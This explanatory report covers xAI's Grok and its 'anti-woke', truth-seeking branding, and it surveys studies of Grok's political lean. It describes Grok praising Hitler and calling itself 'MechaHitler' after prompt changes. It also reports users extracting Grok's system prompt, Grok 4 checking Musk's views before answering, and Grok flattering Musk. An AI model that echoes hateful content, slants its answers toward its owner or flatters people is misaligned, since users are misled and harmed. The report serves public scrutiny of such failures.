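# Elon Musk, xAI and Grok as an "anti-woke" answer to ChatGPT

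## What Musk meant by a truth-seeking, anti-woke AI

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The name also refers to the large language models that run the chatbot, which learn from vast amounts of text to write by predicting the next word. Musk presents Grok as the honest alternative to "woke" chatbots. He uses "woke" as a pejorative for progressive views on race, gender and speech that he thinks people impose at the expense of truth. xAI's stated goal is "truth-seeking", meaning that Grok should say what the evidence supports, even if it offends people.

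xAI took over Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, though most writing about Grok's politics calls it xAI.

### From OpenAI to Grok

Musk helped start OpenAI, the company he now attacks. He was an early investor and co-chaired its board when it opened in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). He resigned from the board in early 2018. OpenAI attributed his departure to a possible conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company, which was developing its own AI for self-driving. Musk later added that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'jerk'* (Prakash, 2023) cites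 a less amicable account from the news site Semafor, in which Musk offered to lead OpenAI and left when its leaders turned him down.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Musk at first told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it was "scary good". But when Altman complained on Twitter that users were coaxing racist and sexist answers out of the company's tools and then taking offence at them, Musk replied on 16 December: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly."

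Two months later, on 17 February 2023, Musk posted "What we need is TruthGPT", according to gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. In an interview that aired on 17 April, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would start a "maximum truth-seeking AI" to make sense of the universe, Fox News reported. He also said he worried that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct". By then, xAI already appeared in a Nevada business filing dated 9 March. In July, Musk presented the company to the public in a live audio discussion and called it "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

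Musk used the phrase "woke mind virus" before the quarrel over ChatGPT. The fact-checking site Snopes found it in his feed as early as December 2021. Fox News quoted his answer when the comedian Bill Maher asked him in April 2023 what it meant, and Musk named hostility to merit and the suppression of free speech. *Musk issues woke AI warning*, an undated item from the radio station AM 920 The Answer, quotes him as adding "very, very divisive identity politics" that same year.

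xAI launched Grok on 3 November 2023 with a post, *Announcing Grok* (2023), that was much lighter in tone than anything Musk had told Carlson. The company modelled the chatbot on the fictional guidebook in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, gave it "a rebellious streak", and promised that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". xAI also wanted its tools to be "useful to people of all backgrounds and political views". The post does not contain the words "woke" or "truth", and xAI conceded in it that the model could "still generate false or contradictory information".

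By March 2026 the company had adopted Musk's vocabulary. A spokesperson told Fox News that its new model, Grok 4.20, was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and that the woke mind virus had "lobotomized" every other major model.

### Where a chatbot's politics come from

Musk describes a deliberate act when he says that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to be woke, but any political slant may be unintended, because a developer shapes a model at several stages and does not intend all the effects. Snoswell describes these stages in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*. In pre-training, the developer chooses the text the model learns from. OpenAI, for example, showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other sources because it rated Wikipedia's quality higher. In fine-tuning, the developer writes a manual of preferred answers, human reviewers or other AI systems judge the model's output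 against it, and the developer uses those judgements to adjust the model.

The operator can also steer the model without retraining it by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. An operator can rewrite this prompt in an afternoon, which is much easier than removing a tendency the model absorbed from billions of pages. Finally, the developer can add filters that block certain requests or answers.

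A left slant in ChatGPT could come from a manual that tells reviewers to reward progressive answers, or from an internet where progressive text is common. Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*, that the complaint of bias stemmed from the internet text.

### The argument about lying

Musk never set out his case against ChatGPT formally, but his remarks between December 2022 and April 2023 add up to this:

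1. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to be politically correct.
2. Political correctness means saying false things.
3. Training an AI to say false things is dangerous.
4. So somebody needs to build a truth-seeking rival.

The first premise is at least partly true. OpenAI built features into ChatGPT to stop it from repeating racism and sexism, and Musk objected to them, as TIME noted in March 2023. It is harder to settle whether the features favoured one side. The early evidence was anecdotal. In February 2023, users found that ChatGPT would not write a poem praising Donald Trump, on the ground that it gave only neutral answers, but would write one praising Joe Biden, as Fortune (2023) reported.

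Better evidence came from a later study of 24 models by the political scientist Andrew Hall and two colleagues. More than 10,000 Americans rated answers to 30 political questions, and on 18 of them they saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats saw the slant too, and that it appeared in Grok as well. OpenAI, by contrast, told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, but that share comes from real traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics. A left slant on contested questions looks real, at least in the models Hall's team tested, which came out before the autumn of 2025. The ratings don't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

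The argument depends on its second premise, which is the weakest. Declining to write a poem about Trump is unequal treatment, but it is not a false statement. In February 2023, Musk replied "Concerning" to another ChatGPT answer. A Twitter user had asked whether someone should utter a racial slur, with nobody near enough to hear it, if that would prevent a deadly bomb blast. ChatGPT said no, on the grounds that using a slur is morally unacceptable in any situation. Many people will find that judgement absurd, but it gets no fact wrong. Musk's own account of the woke mind virus doesn't support the premise either, because he describes divisiveness, hostility to merit and suppression of speech, which may all be bad but are not lying.

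Political caution can still produce falsehoods. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. This is a clear case of what Musk fears, but it shows only that some outputs are false. His reply to Altman went much further by equating training AI to be woke with training it to "lie".

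Experts were most willing to accept Musk's third premise. CMSWire reported that in July 2023 Musk illustrated it with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he said goes wrong when its operators tell it to lie. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, agreed that an untruthful and unreliable AI would be a safety risk. But he thought it was a mistake to tie that risk to political correctness. He told Zahn that "you have to separate the truth from the politics" to be credible on truth.

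Musk has since described another way the same danger could arise. He said other chatbots rated misgendering somebody as worse than global thermonuclear war, and that a very powerful AI with such priorities might conclude that the surest way to prevent misgendering is to kill everyone. A machine that really ranked things that way would be alarming, but the fault would lie in its values, which a perfectly honest machine could share.

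Someone who accepts all three premises might still doubt that Musk was the right person to build the rival. He had backed Republican candidates in the 2022 midterm elections and regularly attacked "woke" politics. "I think what he means by 'truth' is 'agrees with me,'" said the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI. This is a personal attack on Musk and doesn't weaken the three premises, but it does weaken the conclusion somewhat, because whoever builds a truth-seeking AI has to decide thousands of times what counts as true and which questions are open. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, another Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, made the same point without mentioning Musk, saying that what is fair or neutral is partly "a judgment of the designers".

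### The argument about curiosity

Apart from his complaints about ChatGPT, Musk also argued that a truth-seeking AI would be safer for humanity. He told Carlson that an AI that cares about understanding the universe "is unlikely to annihilate humans ...". When he presented xAI in July 2023, he said that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity, so a curious superintelligence would want to keep humanity around.

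Musk preferred this to giving the AI a moral code, for two reasons. Somebody would have to choose whose code to use, and the code might flip into its opposite. The second worry is known as the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. A model that has learned what Luigi is like has most of what it needs to play Waluigi. Musk called his plan "the best thing I can come up with".

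Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. An AI that found humans interesting would have a reason to study them, but not necessarily to want them to do well. It might find human suffering just as instructive as human happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might lose interest in humans once it had learned what it wanted to know. Or it might decide that scanning people and running simulations is a more efficient way to study them than leaving their society intact.

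Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to build such a machine. Developers train a model by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, but many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. If xAI rewards everything that looks like curiosity, the model may explore jungles and distant moons as intended while actually pursuing mathematical complexity. Random noise is more complex than people in this sense, so a powerful enough version might replace people with noise. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to act curious and stop it if the results were bad.

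Alexander shares Musk's unease about programming one culture's morality into a machine, so the plan's criticism of its rivals is stronger than the plan itself. He was less convinced by the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and in his experience it refused to praise Hitler and showed no sign of flipping to the opposite behavior.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, returns to the plan after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. The supplement agrees with Musk that companies' fear of giving offence produces evasive and sometimes biased chatbots, but it treats that problem as almost unrelated to the danger from superintelligence, which seems right. In the argument about lying, "truth-seeking" is a rule for what an AI asserts, while in the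 argument about curiosity it is a goal the AI has. An insatiably curious machine could still deceive everyone it studied, and a chatbot could answer every question truthfully without being curious.

### Four goals under one slogan

The slogan combines at least four goals for a chatbot's answers, and a single question is enough to distinguish them. In early 2026, Musk posted screenshots of four chatbots' answers to the question of whether America is on stolen land.

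- Accuracy means matching the evidence. The United States got some of its land by purchase, some by treaty and some by force, and whether "stolen" fits the whole is partly a moral and legal judgement. An accurate answer would separate the record from the label, and would probably not be one word long.
- Political neutrality means favouring no side. A neutral answer would explain why some people use the word and others reject it, and then stop. Here that sits fairly well with accuracy. On a question where the evidence has settled a partisan dispute, it would not.
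- Willingness to offend means answering even if somebody will be upset. It does not pick out an answer, since a blunt "yes" and a blunt "no" offend different people.
- Agreement with Musk means "no".

Grok 4.20 answered "No", and Musk praised it as the only AI "that doesn't equivocate" on the question. But according to Fox News's description of his screenshots, ChatGPT's "short answer" was "yes", Anthropic's chatbot Claude also concluded "yes", and only Google's Gemini called the matter complex. ChatGPT and Claude may have hedged before answering, but both reached a definite answer, and they differed from Grok most clearly in which answer they gave.

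Other examples that circulated at the time were similar. Grok answered "No" to a yes-or-no question on whether Trump is racist, and the others declined to choose. When a user asked whether Trump was right to authorise the strike on Iran, Grok answered "yes", ChatGPT answered "no", and the other two called the question too nuanced. Musk and other admirers of Grok picked these screenshots, so they are poor evidence of how it usually answers but better evidence of what its promoters count as truth-seeking. A flat "yes" on whether a military strike was right is not neutral, and facts alone could not make it accurate.

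The July 2025 US executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, treats two of the goals as separate principles. Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet both "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

xAI's training instructions for Grok combined opposition to "woke" ideas with neutrality and accuracy. According to Musk Watch, Business Insider reported in February 2025 on the instructions that xAI gave its "tutors", the people who label and judge material for Grok's fine-tuning. In Snoswell's summary, tutors were to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The first of these rules is about neutrality and the second is about accuracy, so following the second will sometimes break the first. Conservatives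 complain of both "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and Snoswell mentions no instruction to watch for faults that liberals complain of.

Musk also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Even if every reply were correct, training on them could bias a model, because contributors would have chosen facts based on whom they annoy. Snoswell could not establish whether xAI trained Grok on the replies.

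## The July 2025 "MechaHitler" posts and the searches for Musk's views

Grok's worst public failures of 2025 stemmed mostly from its system prompt. Two incidents earlier in the year had already shown how easily someone at xAI could change it.

### Altered prompts in February and May

Grok 3 was less than a week old in February 2025 when X users asked it who spread the most misinformation on the platform, and told it to show the instructions it was following. One of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that this employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive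 things on X?*

The instruction didn't work well. Euronews (2025) describes a conversation in which Grok revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title. After xAI removed the instruction, Grok answered "Elon Musk".

The second case involved @grok, the account through which Grok replies publicly to X users who tag it. In mid-May it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what people asked. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes Grok lecturing on the subject in reply to a video of a kitten playing with water. There is no evidence of such a genocide, but Musk and Trump were both promoting the claim at the time. Grok often added that the claim was disputed, which suggests that the new instruction could more easily make Grok raise the topic than endorse the claim.

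xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and restored the earlier prompt. It also promised to review all prompt changes and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Grok had also professed scepticism that month about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

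DiResta pointed out that Musk had accused Google of much the same thing in 2024, when its image generator produced Black Founding Fathers. She thought publishing the prompts could be a good step or could be "transparency theater". The published prompts did give outsiders something to check in July, but the crucial lines were missing.

### From Musk's complaint to the apology

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised an overhaul. But the answer was right, and the pattern goes back to at least 2001, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. The term "truth-seeking" conflates four goals, and Grok's answer met one of them, accuracy, but not another, agreement with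 Musk. Musk also asked that month for politically incorrect facts, and Czopek found that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that second-hand smoke isn't real.

The order of events in July matters for judging the explanations that followed.

- **Friday 4 July.** Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference.
- **Saturday 5 July.** A user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives, in an exchange that Berkowitz (2025), in *Inside Elon Musk's Grok*, dates to that day. In June it had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, according to eWeek.
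- **Sunday 6 July.** xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. NPR gives this date, but a programmer quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, puts the change on Monday.
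- **Monday 7 July.** At about 11 p.m. Pacific time, a code update added a set of old instructions to @grok, as xAI later disclosed.
- **Tuesday 8 July.** Grok praised Hitler. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line and shut @grok down that afternoon.
- **Wednesday 9 July.** Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI released its next model, Grok 4, that night.
- **Night of 11 to 12 July.** xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and published its explanation.
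- **Tuesday 15 July.** xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

The last date comes from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, which summarizes the Times's later test of how these prompt changes shifted Grok's politics. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found the line in the prompt after the 15 July update, but Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* describes the update as removing it. xAI keeps several prompt files for different versions of Grok, which may be why the reports disagree.

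The posts of 8 July began with a reply about an account in the name of Cindy Steinberg. The account, which Czopek describes as a troll account, had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok identified a woman in a video screenshot as the account's owner, apparently wrongly. NPR found what looked like the same video on TikTok from 2021 and no sign that the woman was connected to the account. Grok then singled out the surname as Jewish, using a phrase from an antisemitic meme.

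When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

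The next day, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order covered about 50 posts and made Turkey the first country to censor Grok. A second Turkish order, in September, targeted the whole @grok account, but the account was still accessible when Nazli (2025) wrote *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino resigned as X's chief executive on 9 July, without saying whether the posts were a reason.

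The posts may have briefly lost xAI a deal with the US government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, told staff to remove Grok from a planned contract offering shortly before the announcement. The official reason is unclear, but two employees told Wired that they blamed the posts, according to Futurism. On 14 July, less than a week after the posts, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). In September, the GSA announced that federal agencies could use Grok for $0.42 per organisation (GSA, 2025).

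### Three explanations of the Hitler posts

Many observers first suspected that the published line about politically incorrect claims had caused the posts. It had appeared only days before, and xAI deleted it on the day of the posts. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

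But the line required claims to be well substantiated, and praise of Hitler is not. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi was very confident that adding the line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Grok 4 launched with the same line a day after the posts and had different problems that week. xAI also restored the line within about a week, which would be strange if its own tests had implicated the line.

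Musk said users had manipulated a chatbot that was "too eager to please". Some clearly had. X posts can also carry instructions that are invisible in a screenshot, so users may have prompted some of the worst examples more than is apparent. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Eagerness to please also doesn't explain why the trouble came that week, since people had been trying to provoke chatbots for years. According to PC Gamer, Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, which is close to the company's own account.

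xAI's account is the most detailed of the three. It said that the language model itself was not at fault. The update of 7 July had revived retired code, which attached old instructions to @grok for 16 hours. They described Grok as a "maximally based" and truth-seeking AI, in wording that The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* put in its headline. ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion without caring who dislikes it.) xAI then ran experiments, including ablations, in which engineers take out parts of a system to see which ones matter, and blamed three of the lines:

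- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said that these lines together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hatred already in a thread. This is plausible, since a model that mirrors a neo-Nazi's tone produces a slightly worse post, which the next user builds on and the model then mirrors. The timing also fits, because the 16 hours cover the Hitler posts. According to early reports relayed by thezvi, Grok behaved normally in its private chat window, which suggests the cause was specific to @grok.

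The account doesn't explain everything. Grok's remarks about Jewish executives came more than two days before the code update. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* notes that the tech site Gizmodo was already covering Grok's strange behaviour on Sunday 6 July. If Berkowitz's date is right, the remarks also came before the published line. The remaining explanation would then be whatever xAI changed for the "improved" Grok of 4 July, which the apology did not describe.

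Outsiders can't verify the account either. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, looked through the prompts that xAI had published since May and found that they had never included the line about offending the politically correct. xAI updated the public collection by hand, so it could run instructions that nobody outside had seen. It didn't release the results of its experiments, and nobody else could repeat them on the system as it was on 8 July. Grok's statements don't help, because a chatbot can't reliably report how its developer has configured it. On the evening of the posts, Grok attributed them to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later gave a different explanation.

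Even if the three lines set off the posts, it is puzzling that such ordinary sentences were enough. Willison cites the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that other models can't be pushed into Nazism with a tweak to the prompt. The American Prospect (2025) blames training, arguing that making a model anti-woke also activates its associations with racism, cruelty and Nazism. The idea has some support from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area, such as writing insecure computer code, starts to misbehave in others too. Thezvi thought that retraining had probably played a part, but nobody outside xAI knows what the company trained Grok on that summer. The private Grok behaved normally, which counts against the training explanation if the two versions shared a model.

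The revived instructions most likely caused the posts of 8 July, though Grok's behaviour was already drifting and its safeguards were weaker than its rivals'. xAI called the revival of the code a mistake, and it probably was. But someone at xAI had written the instruction not to fear offending the politically correct, and it matched what Musk had been asking for since 2022.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

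xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The app showed users a version of these steps and any searches the model ran. Within two days, users noticed that some of the searches were for Elon Musk.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and demanded a one-word answer. The steps on his screen were these:

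1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth, and that a search might help because the subject was controversial.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict.
3. It searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
4. It noted that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views could guide the answer.
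5. It answered "Israel".

Willison's question had not mentioned Musk. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the conflict, 54 of its 64 citations were about Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) reports that the news site TechCrunch got similar results on abortion and immigration, and that one answer had a section on Grok's alignment with its founder's views.

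Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, and reporters at the news agency AFP found that it left him out of most answers. In one of their tests, Grok looked for Musk's posts on the New York mayoral election and found none. It still warned that the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*.

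Willison found no instruction from xAI telling Grok to search for Musk's views. He asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt required sources representing all parties on controversial questions. A chatbot's copy of its own prompt may be incomplete, but Willison saw no attempt to hide anything. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant when somebody asked for its own.

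Two variations on the prompt support Willison's explanation. When he changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments instead of a one-word answer. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements on the conflict and answered "Palestine". If Grok had been instructed to follow Musk's views, it would probably still have done so after the change of pronoun, and it should not have searched for its own earlier opinions. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly suggested to the Associated Press that the model took "you" to mean xAI's leadership, in a report The Journal carried as *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

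xAI's explanation of 15 July was essentially the same. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order "to align itself with the company". A similar fault appeared when people asked for its surname. It had none, searched the web, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The scandal of 8 July was now feeding back into the next model.

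Two days earlier, a developer had conceded in a comment in the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In the meantime, xAI added instructions to the prompt. Grok's answers had to come from its independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok ...", and when asked about its identity, it was to distrust what the web and X said about it.

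The searches therefore differ from the February incident, in which somebody gave Grok an instruction that protected Musk. Users could find that instruction by asking Grok for its prompt, and xAI could remove it by deleting a line. In July the model seems to have inferred from what it had learned about its owner that Musk's views should count. Such an inference is harder to detect and correct because it isn't written in the prompt. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, told the Associated Press that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok". His comment leaves open whether xAI's training had rewarded agreement with Musk, deliberately or not. The effect on users was much the same in either case, because a chatbot marketed as truth-seeking was checking its answer against its owner's. Outsiders had little information about the cause, since xAI hadn't published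 a system card, the technical document in which AI companies usually describe a new model.

### The flattery of November 2025

In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, users found that Grok praised Musk extravagantly when they asked it to describe him or compare him with other famous people. It ranked him as "the world's top human". Musk wrote on X that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me".

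Musk had used the same defence in July, but it is weaker here because asking how he compares with another celebrity is hardly an attempt to manipulate Grok. Users can steer a chatbot towards flattery, though, and the most extreme screenshots may have come from people trying to do so. The July patch would not necessarily have helped, because it barred Grok from borrowing Musk's stated beliefs, and Grok could praise him without drawing on anything he has said.

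## Which way the Grok chatbot leans

In tests from 2026, Grok usually came out to the right of its main rivals, but the testers disagree on whether it is right of centre. One reason is that Grok keeps changing, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. Another is that testers use four methods, which measure different things:

- Political quizzes offer the model fixed answers and score them as they would a person's.
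- Readers' ratings come from people who read the model's answers and say which side, if any, they favour.
- In classification of open answers, a researcher or another AI model sorts the answers by the arguments they contain.
- Forced-choice tests make the model pick one answer or candidate and forbid hedging.

### Quizzes and the early Grok

The researcher David Rozado gave Grok a political quiz in December 2023, a month after its launch, and it scored as left-libertarian. Musk promised to move it closer to neutral. The following August, AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) reported on a study in which Grok and 23 other models all gave largely progressive answers. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk's "Anti-Woke" Grok AI Seems to…* describes Altman asking Grok who would make the better president, to which it answered Kamala Harris.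 That answer is consistent with the other results, though a single question from a rival is weak evidence.

Researchers often use quizzes because they are easy to run and repeat. But Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, warns that the quizzes may be badly calibrated and that choosing from fixed answers doesn't resemble the way people use chatbots. He now combines four methods, one of which compares a model's wording with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

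In the second half of 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave two quizzes to the paid version of Grok and to six other chatbots, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They used the Political Compass, which has 62 statements and scores economic and social views separately, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats, pressed the chatbot up to five times if it refused, and entered its most frequent answer.

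On the Political Compass, Grok scored clearly to the right of its earlier results. Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal", a left-leaning group. The study is therefore good evidence that Grok had moved right, but not that it had become right-leaning overall.

### The rightward push of 2025

In September 2025, the New York Times measured how xAI's prompt changes that summer had affected Grok's politics. Its reporters used the API, the interface for developers, to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder reports that the reporters recreated older versions of Grok by attaching the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. This method measures the effect of the prompts but could miss the effect of any retraining xAI did in the same months.

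By the 11 July version, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the "politically incorrect" prompt of 6 July, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents, which was closer to Musk's view but further from the evidence. When asked how many genders there are, Grok said "potentially infinite" on 8 July but only two on 11 July.

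Musk also intervened over individual answers. In July 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep the population from shrinking. Brookings attributes Grok's shift mostly to fine-tuning, but a day leaves little time for fine-tuning. The Times also reproduced a broad shift by changing only the prompts.

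### What readers and coders found

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Americans who rated chatbots' answers for Andrew Hall's study saw xAI's models as the second most left-slanted, after OpenAI's, and that Republicans and Democrats agreed on this. The raters could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that when his team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, Grok was rated the most left-slanted of all.

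Grok scored furthest left just after xAI had pushed it right. Hall's team gave every model a short system prompt about length and style, so the raters probably saw answers written without the prompts that xAI uses on X. The business version of Grok, which runs without those prompts, also gave the Times more neutral answers than the public version.

Readers' ratings measure how slanted an answer seems, which matters for trust, but Hall acknowledges that a factually correct answer can seem slanted. He also discloses that Meta, which develops rival models, pays him for advice on matters unrelated to the research. He is more critical of Anthropic and OpenAI, which published tests of their own models' political bias in late 2025 and used their own models as graders. In his team's data, AI graders often disagreed with American readers about which answers were slanted.

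In June 2026, the Washington Post put questions from Hall's study to six models through the API, asking for answers of at most 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. To check that the results were stable, the Post then asked every question five more times and had an OpenAI model classify those answers. Schaul doesn't mention web search.

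Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, including Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab markets as conservative. But 40% of Grok's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and fewer contained only right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The left-only share was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost always gave both sides.

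OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit does encourage one-sided answers, although Gemini still fit both sides in. The scoring is also debatable. One question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Opposing wars of conquest presumably counted as left-leaning, though it seems a poor sign of political lean. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, but it reported that OpenAI's model had the most skewed results.

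A month earlier, the start-up Forum AI reached a different conclusion about Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and foreign affairs. The chatbots evidently had web access, since their answers cited news outlets. The biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right.

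This finding gives the direction of Grok's biased answers but not their number, so it doesn't show how far Grok leans overall. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, once ran news partnerships at Meta and argues that outside companies like Forum AI should do this kind of testing. The accuracy result may matter more, since xAI promises a truthful chatbot. Nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained a factual error, the highest rate of the four chatbots, compared with almost 36% across all four.

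### The same Grok 4.3 in Sweden

Grok 4.3, the version that the Post tested, looked more conservative in a study of Sweden's 2026 election. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voter guides. The models had to write 77 texts about each proposal, including essays, speeches and press releases. The researchers mention no web search. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored every text from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it).

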